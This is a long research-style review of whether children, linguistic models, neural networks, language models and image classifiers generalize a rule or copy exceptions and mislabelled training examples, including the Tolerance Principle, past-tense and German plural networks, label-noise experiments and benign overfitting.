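Step 4 assumes that exceptions are no more common than regular words, so that they make up a share e/N of the words people use. But the most frequent English verbs are mostly irregular. A speaker would find those near the top of the exception list, so the rule should save more time than the formula implies, and the real limit on exceptions for English verbs should be higher.

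Under the principle, a learner with a faulty teacher would store the teacher's mistakes as exceptions and apply the rule to everything new, as long as the number of mistakes stayed below the limit. Above the limit, the learner would memorize every item and have no rule for new ones. With an error rate of 10%, the learner would still learn the rule from a list of 1,000 items, which could have 145 exceptions, but not from a list of a million.

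Children's speech gives some evidence that memorized exceptions don't spread to other cases. Belth and colleagues cite an estimate that children wrongly extend irregular patterns to other verbs, as in *bote* for *bit*, only 0.2% of the time. In a classic experiment with invented words, only one child in 86 gave *glang* as the past tense of *gling*. However, irregular verbs are correct exceptions rather than teachers' mistakes, and children hear a great many regular verbs alongside them.

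The principle is less reassuring about errors that follow a pattern. It applies to one proposed rule at a time, and a rule that includes the teacher's mistake may have fewer exceptions than the correct one. In the 100 addition problems, for example, the overseer forgot to carry in all five sums that needed it. "Add correctly" therefore has five exceptions, well under the limit of 21.7, while "add each column and never carry" has none. Both rules pass, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

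A learner can also adopt mistakes as a narrower rule. Belth and colleagues built a program that looks for a rule covering all the words and, if none passes, divides the words into groups and tries again within each group. German plurals require this division because none of their five main endings is common enough for all the rest to be treated as exceptions. The program therefore looks for endings that work for nouns of a particular gender or final sound. If the broad rule had failed and a teacher's mistakes were confined to one such group, the program could learn them as the rule for that group.

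### Tests on children and infants

Schuler, Yang and Newport tested the principle in 2016 with an invented language that had nine nouns. In one version, five nouns were regular and four were exceptions, just within the limit of 4.1 exceptions. In the other, three were regular and six were exceptions. Children formed a productive rule from the first version but not from the second. Adults seemed to use each form in proportion to how often they had heard it.

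The children's result fits the principle, but it also fits a much simpler explanation, that children adopt any pattern that covers more than half the nouns. Regular nouns were the majority in the first version and the minority in the second.

A 2023 experiment by Rushen Shi and Emeryse Emond is a better test, because most of the examples followed the rule whether the number of exceptions was below or above the limit. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) summarize it in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*. Fourteen-month-old infants heard 16 sentences, with varying numbers of exceptions to a word-order rule. The limit for 16 items is 5.77 exceptions. The infants learned the rule with 5 exceptions but not with 6. They did about as well with 5 exceptions as with none, which suggests a sharp boundary.

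Even this result doesn't quite confirm the derivation. As Alves points out, N/ln N is an approximation for long lists, yet researchers apply it to very short ones. This makes no difference for nine nouns, since the inequality in step 4 also allows four exceptions, but it does for 16 sentences. With 6 exceptions, the average search takes 4.67 steps with the rule and 4.73 without it, so the infants should still have learned the rule. They behaved as the approximation predicts instead. N/ln N may therefore describe where learning stops even if search time isn't the reason.

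The principle counts only the number of different words, but Gaja Jarosz and colleagues reported in 2025 that adults learning an invented language were influenced by both that number and how often each word occurred. Researchers have also usually had to decide which rule a child is considering and which words that rule covers. Those choices determine *N* and *e*, and therefore whether the principle succeeds. Belth and colleagues wrote their program partly so that it, rather than the researcher, would make them.

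### A test on a small language model

Friedman and colleagues then tested whether a language model has a similar limit. They used BabyBERTa, a small transformer that learns by filling in hidden words and is designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears. They trained many copies from scratch, varying the number of training sentences and the share that broke the rule.

In Friedman and colleagues' first experiment, each sentence consisted of three made-up words followed by the same three in a different order. The rule was to swap the first two, so A B C became B A C. The exceptions swapped the last two instead. The researchers then showed each model 1,000 pairs of sentences made of new words. One sentence in each pair followed the rule, and the other used an order that had never appeared in training. A model was right if it gave the rule-following sentence the higher probability.

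Many models scored highly even when the number of exceptions was well over N/ln N. Friedman and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in accuracy at that limit in six sets of results and found no significant drop. Repetition also mattered, contrary to the principle. With 4,000 sentences, the models learned nothing from four passes through the data but a substantial amount from ten.

This experiment is a weak test of exceptions because the alternative in each pair was an order the model had never seen, so a model could score well without preferring the rule to the exceptions. The second experiment avoids this problem. Its training items were strings of 16 binary digits, which began with 1 if they followed the rule and 0 if they did not. The two strings in each test pair differed only in their first digit, so the model had to choose between the majority pattern and the minority one. Accuracy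 fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, again with no significant drop at the limit.

BabyBERTa also needed thousands of sentences to learn the word-order rule, while infants have learned similar rules from as few as eight sentences, each repeated four times. Results from a model this small can't show how large language models behave, but other networks have also learned rules with more exceptions than the limit allows. Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network on 420 verbs, 84 of them irregular. N/ln N allows only about 70 exceptions, yet the network still gave many new verbs the *-ed* ending. Doshi and colleagues trained networks on clock arithmetic with 35% of the answers wrong, which exceeds the limit for any list of more than 17 items, and the networks still solved nearly all new problems.

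## Recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks given rules with exceptions

Kirov and Cotterell (2018) reopened the debate over verbs in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* by training a type of network built for translation to form the English past tense. They argued that most of Pinker and Prince's objections were valid for the 1986 network but not for newer ones.

Their model was an encoder-decoder, which joins two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the sounds of a verb one at a time. The decoder then produces the past tense one sound at a time, using a mechanism called attention to give more weight to the input sounds most relevant at each step. The sounds stay in order, so the model doesn't need the overlapping triples used in 1986. The decoder can produce any string of sounds, so nobody has to supply candidate answers.

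Kirov and Cotterell used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and trained the network on 80% of them. Each verb counted once, however common it is in speech. After 100 passes through the data, the network was right on 99.9% of the regular verbs and 97.6% of the irregular verbs it had trained on. It was right on 98.9% of the regular verbs and 28.6% of the irregular verbs it had not trained on.

The last figure is low because nothing about the word *throw* shows that its past tense is *threw*. A person who had never heard the verb would probably say *throwed*, as the network did. All the network's mistakes on new irregular verbs were regular past tenses like this one. Most of the few verbs it got right resembled a verb in the training set, as *retell* resembles *tell* and *sling* resembles *cling*.

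Kirov and Cotterell also ran a program by the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules. It got every new regular verb right but no irregular verbs, not even those it had trained on. The network stored nearly all the exceptions and still got about 99 of every 100 new regular verbs right. One of its rare mistakes on regular verbs was *thun* for *thin*, apparently by analogy with *spin–spun*.

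Kirov and Cotterell trained the network on the same verbs throughout, avoiding the change in training verbs that Pinker and Prince had criticized. The network showed no overall dip in accuracy on irregular verbs, but its answers for individual verbs did go back and forth. It gave *clinged* after 5 passes, *clung* after 11, *clinged* again after 14 and *clung* after 18, and it was still switching after more than 20 passes. Kirov and Cotterell compare this with Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman's proposal that children alternate between the correct and overregularized forms of irregular verbs, at different times for different verbs.

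### The same network, trained many times

Kirov and Cotterell reported results from one trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 copies, ten on each of two lists of verbs. Copies trained on the same list differed only in their random starting weights. All the copies learned the training verbs almost perfectly, but they differed on invented verbs such as *spling* and *scride*, for which Albright and Hayes had recorded people's answers.

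Corkery and her colleagues measured how closely each copy's probabilities for past-tense forms of invented verbs matched the share of people who had produced each form. The correlation ranged across copies from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular forms. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were at the high end of the 20 copies' range. The copies nearly always agreed on the most likely past tense, which was usually the regular one, but they seldom agreed on the second most likely. A near-perfect score on the training verbs is therefore a poor guide to how a given copy will treat new ones.

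People differ too, so perhaps each copy should be treated as one speaker. Corkery and colleagues trained 50 copies and drew 100 answers per verb from each. The pooled answers matched people's fairly well for regular forms (0.45) but poorly for irregular forms (0.19), and they included too many irregular forms overall. The copies favoured an irregular past tense for four of the invented verbs, or 7%, whereas people did so for only one. One copy turned *stip* into *stup*, although the real verbs closest to *stip* in the network's internal representation were regular.

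The networks matched people better early in training. After ten passes, the average correlation was 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones, but the networks produced only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs correctly. After 100 passes they had learned those verbs, and both correlations had fallen to about 0.3. Learning the exceptions may have distorted how the networks treated new verbs. The drop could also have come from the further training on regular verbs, or from the networks' answers becoming more lopsided, with nearly all the probability on a single form.

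### German plurals, where no ending has a majority

In English, the regular past tense ending *-ed* is also the most common one, so it can't be used to test whether a network has learned when a rule applies or has only picked up the most common pattern. German plurals allow this test. In 1995, Gary Marcus and colleagues argued that the rare ending *-s* is the German default, which speakers use for names, acronyms and words unlike any they know. They predicted that neural networks would fail on it because networks extend frequent patterns.

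To test this, McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns (*Inflecting when there's no majority*, 2020). Half of the nouns rhymed with real ones, like *Bral*, and half had rare combinations of sounds, like *Plaupf*. The researchers also trained 25 copies of the encoder-decoder on about 8,700 real nouns. The copies got 89% of unseen real nouns right, and the researchers then gave them the invented ones.

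| Ending | Share of German nouns | Speakers: rhyming | Speakers: odd-sounding | Network: rhyming | Network: odd-sounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-(e)n* | 48% | 25% | 35% | 6% | 3% |
| *-e* | 27% | 45% | 45% | 68% | 92% |
| none | 17% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| *-er* | 4% | 17% | 7% | 22% | 3% |
| *-s* | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

The speakers only partly supported the 1995 account. They used *-s* more for odd-sounding nouns, but they also used *-(e)n* more for those nouns, and far more often than *-s*. The networks, by contrast, gave *-e* to almost every odd-sounding noun. McCurdy and colleagues had presented all the invented nouns as neuter, and *-e* is the most common ending among neuter nouns in the data (52%) and among nouns that rhyme with the invented ones (73%). So the networks had learned the most common ending among similar nouns, not just the most common ending in German, and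 they relied on it even more heavily when a noun sounded strange.

Like other learners that favour the majority, such a network would repeat an overseer's mistakes in new cases if those mistakes outnumbered the correct answers among similar examples. It might do so most confidently in unfamiliar cases, where people's answers vary.

On real nouns, the networks did much better with the German plural ending *-er* than with *-s*, though the two are about equally rare. They scored 0.84 on *-er* and 0.60 on *-s*, on a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. Nouns that take *-s* have little in common, which gives a network few clues to where the ending belongs. Unrelated mistakes by overseers likewise give it fewer clues than a patterned error does. *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes* (2021) found that a recurrent network relied on features of the nouns that also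 matter in rule-based accounts of German, but also took shortcuts.

### Exceptions that leak

When a network gives *thun* as the past tense of *thin*, it has applied an irregular pattern to a regular verb. Linguists call this over-irregularization. It is the reverse of saying *goed*, which applies the regular rule to an irregular verb. If the irregular forms had been an overseer's mistakes, *thun* would be an error that spread from them to a verb that follows the rule.

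Children rarely extend irregular patterns to verbs that don't take them, in English or in other languages. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) puts the rate at under 1% for German participles and 0.01% in Spanish. Children far more often make the opposite mistake of applying the regular rule to irregular verbs.

*Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models* (Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) bears on whether modern networks show the same tendency when they learn from as little as a child does. The researchers trained networks on no more than 1,000 words, because children need only a few hundred. Kirov and Cotterell's network had thousands. The English and German words came from speech to children, and in the main condition common words were more likely to enter the training set, just as children are more likely to hear them. One network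 was a transformer that worked letter by letter, and the other was a transducer, which builds the new form by editing the old one. *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, published by Kodner's group in 2025, also includes an encoder-decoder.

In English, most of the transformer's mistakes were over-irregularized forms or errors unlike any a child makes. The transducer overregularized more often than it over-irregularized, but Kodner and colleagues note that the gap was much smaller than in children, who overregularize an order of magnitude more often than they over-irregularize. The transducer's error rate rose and fell repeatedly as its vocabulary grew, unlike the single dip and recovery in a child's accuracy.

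Arabic is a harder test because it has so many irregular patterns. Some nouns form the plural with an ending, as in English. Others change internally, following one of about 30 templates. Children learning Palestinian Arabic go through a period when they put the feminine ending on nouns that should take the masculine one or change internally. The transducer also put endings on nouns that should have changed internally. But in most of its errors it used a wrong template, sometimes on nouns that needed only an ending. For example, it gave *mašrūb* the plural *mašārīb* instead of *mašrūbāt*. Children very rarely use a wrong template on either kind of noun. The transformer made similar errors. The transducer's accuracy rose steadily, with no dip.

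*Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports a related mismatch for a pattern in the stems of Spanish verbs.

*Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection* (Payne and Kodner, 2025) reviews studies of recurrent encoder-decoders, transducers and transformers. Payne and Kodner found that accuracy had improved enormously since the 1980s but that two old faults remained. The networks extended irregular patterns too freely, and they did not go from *went* to *goed* and back to *went* as children do. Because both faults persisted across several architectures, Payne and Kodner suggest that they are "innate" to neural networks in general.

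The evidence that exceptions leak is stronger than the evidence that leaking is inherent to networks. Kodner and colleagues classified the errors from only one of their five random samples of words, and Corkery's copies show how misleading a single run can be. The amount of data also matters a lot. Kirov and Cotterell's network, trained on over 3,000 verbs, made hardly any errors like *thun*. With a few hundred words, a verb like *thin* has fewer regular neighbours to keep it regular, and the common words that fill a small sample are more often irregular. Children face the same shortage and still keep exceptions from spreading, so it seems fair to conclude that networks need more correct examples than children do to contain an exception, but not that exceptions always leak.

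The missing regression also matters for faulty feedback. A child who regresses has memorized *went* before the rule takes over, whereas Corkery's networks learned regular verbs first and irregular ones slowly afterwards. When the exceptions are an overseer's mistakes, it would be useful to have an early period in which the network follows the rule even where its training answers break it. Du and colleagues' language model went through such a period with the false sums in its training data.

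### One set of exceptions, three architectures

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) made up a language for *Compositionality decomposed*, which let them choose how common the exceptions were, as an experimenter can't with real verbs. Its sentences are instructions for changing strings of letters. *Echo* repeats the last letter, so *echo A B C* gives A B C C. *Reverse* puts the letters in reverse order, *prepend* puts a second string in front of the first, and *remove first* deletes the first of two strings. Instructions can be nested, and the inner one is carried out first, so *reverse echo A B C* gives C C B A.

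The researchers generated about 100,000 examples and trained a recurrent encoder-decoder, a convolutional network and a transformer on 85% of them. With no exceptions in the data, the recurrent model was right on 79% of new examples, the convolutional network on 85% and the transformer on 92%.

For the exception test, they picked four pairs of instructions and changed what each pair meant:

| Instruction | Answer under the rule | Answer in training |
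|---|---|---|
| reverse echo A B C | C C B A | A B C C |
| prepend remove first A, B, C | C B | A B |
| echo remove first A, B C | B C C | A B C |
| prepend reverse A B, C | C B A | A B B |

The training data never showed any of these pairs with its normal meaning. A model could output C C B A only by combining what it had learned about *reverse* and *echo* in other sentences. So the data contained the parts of the correct rule, unlike the list of sums in which every carry was wrong.

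In the main version, exceptions made up 0.1% of the occurrences of the rarer instruction in each pair. During training, the researchers tracked how often each model gave the altered answer from its training data to an exception and how often it overgeneralized by giving the rule's answer instead. Overgeneralization peaked at 68% for the recurrent model, 79% for the convolutional network and 88% for the transformer.

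The convolutional network and the transformer then gradually switched to the altered answers with repeated exposure to the exceptions. The convolutional network switched most cleanly, giving few answers that matched neither the rule nor the alteration. The recurrent model stopped following the rule on many exceptions without learning the altered answers, and its final accuracy was much lower on the exceptions than on the rest of the data.

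Hupkes and colleagues repeated the test with other frequencies:

| Exceptions, as a share of the rarer instruction | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Kept to the rule | Learned some exceptions | Kept to the rule |
| 0.1% | Rule first, then often neither answer | Rule first, then the exceptions | Rule first, then the exceptions |
| 0.5% | Hardly any overgeneralization | Hardly any overgeneralization | Hardly any overgeneralization |

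If the altered answers had been an overseer's mistakes, the recurrent model and the transformer would have ignored them at the lowest frequency, even at the end of training. At 0.1%, they would have ignored the mistakes if training had stopped early, but reproduced them otherwise. At 0.5%, they would have favored the rule over the mistakes at almost no point in training. These shares are all far below the 35% share of random wrong answers that Doshi and colleagues' regularized networks corrected. A network seems to need very few repetitions to learn a mistake that recurs in the same form.

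Hupkes and colleagues use the word "memorize" for the final stage, which may be slightly misleading. Each altered pair followed a consistent new rule, so a model could have learned to treat *reverse echo* as *echo* without storing any particular example. They scored the models only on the altered training items, not on new sentences with the same pairs, so the results can't show whether the models stored individual errors or would also make them in new sentences.

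Hupkes and colleagues warn against reading their results as general claims about recurrent, convolutional or transformer networks. They ran each model three times, with settings taken from earlier work on translation, and the models differed in depth and training method as well as in architecture. The rise and fall of overgeneralization is better supported, since it appeared in all three architectures.

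Another of their tests shows that a learned rule can be narrow. In training, the instructions applied only to strings of up to five letters. On longer strings, the recurrent model's accuracy fell to zero. The transformer handled some strings of up to nine letters correctly, and the convolutional network handled a few of 12 or 13. Marcus had raised the same worry about networks that learn to copy only the digits they were trained on.

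Hupkes and colleagues' transformer strongly favoured the rule, while Kodner and colleagues' transformer erred in the opposite direction and over-irregularized. The most likely explanation is the difference in training data. The first had some 85,000 examples and a handful of exceptions, while the second had at most 1,000 words, many of them irregular.

### Pretrained language models

All the networks so far started from random weights and learned a single task. Pretraining exposes a language model to a vast amount of ordinary text, which contains unlabeled examples of both the rules of English and their exceptions.

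*Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (Leong and Linzen, 2023) studied exceptions to the English passive. Most English verbs that take an object can be made passive, but a few sound wrong in that form. For example, *The vacation lasted five days* is fine, but *Five days was lasted by the vacation* is not. Text doesn't label these exceptions, so a learner has to infer them from the absence of such sentences. Leong and Linzen collected people's ratings of passive sentences with a range of verbs and found that the probabilities from GPT-2, a model from 2019, correlated highly with the ratings.

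One proposal for how a model could learn this is the entrenchment hypothesis, that learners who often encounter a verb in the active but hardly ever in the passive conclude that the passive is wrong. Consistent with this, Leong and Linzen found that the less often a verb occurs in the passive relative to the active, the worse its passive sounds. But frequency did not explain how bad some verbs sound in the passive, so learners may also use other clues, such as meaning.

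The result shows that a language model can hold a general rule together with exceptions to it, but not how the model treats a word that wasn't in its training data. Such words are central to the old dispute over whether generalization relies on rules or on similarity to known words. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) addresses this dispute by studying how GPT-J, an open model from 2021, turns adjectives into nouns. English mostly uses *-ity* or *-ness*, and some groups of adjectives take one of the two very regularly: *available* becomes *availability*, and *selfish* becomes *selfishness*. Other groups vary, as in *curious–curiosity* and *nervous–nervousness*.

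Hofmann and colleagues fitted two older models of human learning to GPT-J's own training data and compared their predictions for invented adjectives with GPT-J's. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other worked by analogy, comparing a new adjective with every stored one. In its simplest form, an analogical learner chooses *-ity* for a new adjective *x* with probability

P(-ity) = (total similarity of *x* to stored adjectives that take *-ity*) / (total similarity of *x* to all stored adjectives)

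For regular groups of adjectives, the two models matched GPT-J equally well, as expected, because a rule and an analogy give the same answer when every similar adjective takes *-ity*. For the groups that vary, the analogical model matched GPT-J much better. GPT-J was also sensitive to how common individual words were, even in the regular groups. A rule that applies to every member of a group alike would not produce that sensitivity.

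The formula shows how wrong examples would affect such a learner. Suppose a new adjective has ten equally similar neighbours, all of which should take *-ity*. If one of them has the wrong ending in the training data, the learner will give the new adjective the wrong ending 10% of the time, or never if it always picks the likelier ending. If six of the ten are wrong, it will give the wrong ending 60% of the time, or always. Mistakes on words that do not resemble the new adjective make almost no difference.

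GPT-J is small and old by current standards, and its training text mostly used these nouns correctly. Its results don't establish whether stronger models also generalize by analogy on tasks with a firmer rule, such as arithmetic. A model could not add reliably by recalling similar sums, since 3012 + 2473 and 3012 + 2483 look almost the same but have different answers.

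## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Large collections of labeled photographs are convenient for studying mistakes because an experimenter can corrupt any share of the labels and still know the right ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label with a random one in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. A convolutional network called Inception matched 100% of the random training labels but got only 9.78% of new photographs right, about what guessing would achieve. With the same settings and the true labels, the network also matched 100% of its training labels, but it got about 86% of new photographs right. On ImageNet, a larger version matched 95.20% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes.

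Zhang and colleagues showed that networks have ample capacity to memorize wrong labels, so we can't count on limited capacity to make them ignore mistakes. Regularization didn't reliably prevent memorization either. The ImageNet network trained with regularization still matched about 90% of the random labels, although weight decay stopped one smaller network from fitting them. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

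However, networks learn some things faster than others. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained 100 copies of a network for one pass through the data. With true labels, nearly all the copies got certain images right and certain others wrong, which suggests they had learned patterns that many images share. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty. In other runs with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training labels, and then fell. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, found that networks assigned many mislabelled images to their true classes before learning the wrong labels, much as Du and colleagues' language model at first got its mislabelled sums right.

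Stopping training early is therefore one way to make a network ignore errors, and slowing memorization is another. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slowed it the most without reducing accuracy on real data. But networks with dropout can still memorize errors. In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) put wrong labels on 80% of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks with dropout or weight decay soon matched far more than 20% of the labels, so they had memorized many wrong ones. The researchers proved that if a network's weights contain no information about the label noise, the network must disagree with at least 80% of these labels. If the weights contain one bit of that information per image, the minimum drops to 40.5%. They then trained a network using weight changes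 that a second network had predicted without seeing the labels. It matched about 20% of the training labels and did well on clean images, so it had mostly ignored the errors.

### A hundred random labels for every right one

In the experiments above, each added mistake also removed a correct label. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) separated the two effects by keeping all the correct labels and adding random ones. The best results came from convolutional networks, including ResNets, which have shortcuts that let the signal skip layers.

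| Images | Random labels per correct label | Network | Accuracy on clean new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 101-layer ResNet | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 18-layer ResNet | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

Because random labels are sometimes right by luck, about 11 of every 101 labels in the MNIST case were right, compared with the 10.1 expected by chance. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. A perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, reached only 40% accuracy with the same labels, and feed-forward networks with more layers fell in between.

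Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured one wrong class. They trained a 4-layer convolutional network on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, and gradually made one wrong digit as common among the labels as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two digits were almost equally common, then dropped. A favoured digit that networks easily confuse with the right one did about as much harm as a randomly chosen one, or if anything slightly less.

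A small lead is enough because the network's answer is the digit it rates most probable. With 20 uniformly random labels for each correct one, the right digit has 3 of every 21 labels (14%) and each wrong digit has 2 (9.5%). A network that gave each digit exactly its share of the probability would be very unsure, but its top answer would always be right. Mandelshtam and Komarova's counter also amplified whichever form was most common.

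Training reaches this result by averaging. The network changed its weights after each batch of 128 images. Within a batch, the changes from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made the network more robust, as this explanation predicts, and when the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall at all as they increased the noise. The network still needed enough correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

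The experiment provides less evidence about whether networks memorize mistakes. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, so one picture of a 7 might appear once labeled as a 7 and 100 times with random labels. A network can't match contradictory labels for the same picture, so at best it can give the most common one. In a smaller check on MNIST, with 2,500 correct labels, they put the noisy labels on other images instead and got almost the same accuracy.

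Their noise also depended only on an image's class. Suppose an overseer labels every 7 with a bar through it as a 1. Most 7s would still have the right label, but no barred 7 would. The MNIST results can't show whether a network trained on those labels would classify a new barred 7 as a 7 or a 1.

### A linear example with cats and dogs

A small linear model with invented numbers shows why a shared feature matters so much. The model has to distinguish 50 photographs of cats from 50 of dogs. Each photograph has a shared signal, which is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and a private feature of strength 5 that no other photograph has, such as a particular pattern of leaves in the background. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs "cat" if the total is positive.

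Training has to bring the total to exactly +1 for every photograph labelled "cat" and −1 for every one labelled "dog". Many sets of weights would do this. Assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as ordinary gradient descent does in a linear model whose weights start at zero. With *n* photographs, *k* of them mislabelled, and private features of strength *b*, the weight on the shared signal is

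w = (n − 2k) / (n + b²)

If all the labels are right, w = 100/125 = 0.8. The model has never seen a new cat's private feature and gives it no weight, so the cat scores 0.8.

If five of the cats are labelled "dog", the weight on the shared signal falls to 90/125 = 0.72. Each mislabelled cat gets 0.72 from that signal and needs a total of −1, so its private feature has to contribute −1.72, which takes a weight of −0.344. The model stores the five errors in the weights on these private features. New photographs don't have these features, so new cats score 0.72, new dogs score −0.72, and the model classifies all of them correctly.

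Next, suppose that the five mislabelled cats have striped coats, a feature also of strength 5, and that no other animal in the training set has stripes. One weight on stripes can now provide most of the score reduction needed to fit all five wrong labels, which takes less total weight than five large private weights. The best solution puts 0.78 on the shared signal, −0.297 on stripes and only −0.06 on each mislabelled cat's private feature. A new striped cat scores 0.78 − 1.48 = −0.70, so the model classifies every striped cat as a dog.

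| Training set | Score of a new plain cat | Score of a new striped cat |
|---|---|---|
| All labels right, no stripes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five cats mislabelled, no stripes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Five cats mislabelled, the only striped ones | 0.78 | −0.70 |
| Five striped cats mislabelled, 20 striped cats right | 0.75 | 0.61 |

In the last row, correctly labelled striped cats limit the error. Five of them would be barely enough to do this, giving a new striped cat a score of 0.07. In effect, the model gives a new striped cat the majority label among the striped cats it was trained on, and the general signal for cats decides the label when they are evenly split.

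Even a random mistake can cause some errors on new images. If a new photograph of a cat shares half of a mislabelled cat's private feature, perhaps because someone took both pictures in the same garden, it scores 0.72 − 2.5 × 0.344 = −0.14 and the model classifies it as a dog. Feldman and Zhang's pairs of look-alike images in ImageNet suggest that real photographs overlap in this way. The harm from random mistakes therefore depends on how much other images share the mislabelled images' private features.

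### When fitting the mistakes does no harm

A model overfits when it fits chance features of its training data, and statisticians traditionally expected this to ruin its predictions. The linear example is a case of what they now call benign overfitting, in which the model fits every wrong label and still predicts about as well as possible.

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved that a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin can fit wrong labels and still have close to the minimum error on new items, if it has enough weights relative to the data. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) extends this kind of guarantee to neural networks trained by gradient descent, for data in which a linear rule separates the classes except for the mislabeled items.

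Chatterji and Long even let an adversary choose which labels to corrupt, up to a limited share. Their result still doesn't cover the striped cats, because the adversary controls only the labels. The inputs are scattered randomly around the centre of their class, so any feature that a group of them happens to share is weak compared with the difference between the classes. Stripes of strength 5, against a class signal of strength 1, would break that assumption.

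Memorizing wrong labels seems to harm real image classifiers even when the mistakes are random. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) distinguishes three outcomes for a model that fits all its labels. As the training set grows, its predictions may approach the best possible ones (benign), settle at a somewhat higher error (tempered), or become arbitrarily bad (catastrophic). ResNets trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels did not approach the best possible predictions, so the harm was limited but not eliminated. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, likewise reports from earlier work that memorized noise is nearly harmless in certain special settings but does substantial damage in typical deep learning.

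Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that every model that fits all its labels stores the same amount of information about the noise in them. The models differ in how much of that information affects their answers to new questions. In one test, five learners of different kinds, none of them a neural network, were trained on 4,096 items with about 15% of the labels flipped at random. All five matched practically every training label. One kept a table of the training items and answered new questions by majority vote among items with the same relevant feature. Its error on new items was 0.1 percentage points above the minimum. Another copied the label of the most similar training item, and its error was 12.5 points above the minimum.

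Nikolaou measures this leakage by training a model repeatedly on fresh data and recording how much its answer to a given question varies. An answer that depends on which mistakes are in the training set will change from one run to the next. In practice, one can split a single dataset in half, train a model on each half and count their disagreements, without knowing the right answers. On 15 real datasets with noisy labels, choosing the type of model with the fewest disagreements came closer to the best choice than choosing by performance on held-out labels.

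Comparing models can reveal the damage from random errors, but it can fail when one wrong label is more common than the others. Two models trained on halves of the cat photographs would both learn to call striped cats dogs, because both halves would contain striped cats with that label. The models would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

### Mistakes that affect only cats

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested how an image classifier handles labelling mistakes confined to one recognizable group. They sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, then labelled 30% of the training cats as objects, so only 3% of all the labels were wrong. They trained a ResNet until it matched every label, without telling it which animals were cats. It then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its answers for other animals were largely unaffected.

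The network repeated the mistake on cats it had never seen, but only cats were affected. In the linear example, by contrast, the correct labels on most striped cats outweighed the wrong labels on the rest. Seventy per cent of the training cats had the right label, so a network that followed the majority would have classified all the new cats correctly. When Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled one class as another at various rates, the error rate on new images rose roughly in step with the rate in training, instead of staying at zero until the wrong label became more common than the right one. Adults in Hudson Kam and Newport's experiments similarly reproduced inconsistent determiners at about the rate they had heard them.

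Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this holds generally for models that match all their training labels. Take any group of images that the same kind of network could learn to recognize from that much data. Then

share of new images in the group that the model labels *y* ≈ share of training images in the group labelled *y*

They prove the conjecture for a method that copies the label of the most similar training item, and their experiments support it for neural networks, decision trees and other learners. A plain feed-forward network didn't show the effect with the cats because it couldn't tell cats from dogs well enough. If the conjecture is right, more capable networks will reproduce finer patterns in their overseers' mistakes, because they can recognize more groups.

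Stopping training early also removed the effect. This may help reconcile the result with that of Rolnick and colleagues, whose networks did follow the majority. Most of those networks were given the same picture with several different labels, so the best they could do was give the most common one. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment, each picture had one label, and the network kept training until it had fitted even the cats labelled as objects. Making the correct label the most common one seems to be enough while the network is learning what images have in common, but not always once it has memorized the exceptions.

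### Where the wrong labels sit

If a trained classifier kept its memorized mistakes in one place, someone could remove them. Stephenson and colleagues found evidence that these mistakes are concentrated in the last layers. They shuffled half the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and examined how each layer of a convolutional network grouped the images. After the network had memorized the wrong labels, its early layers still grouped the mislabelled images by their true class, and only the late layers grouped them by their wrong labels. Resetting late layers to their weights from earlier in training restored much of the network's accuracy on new images.

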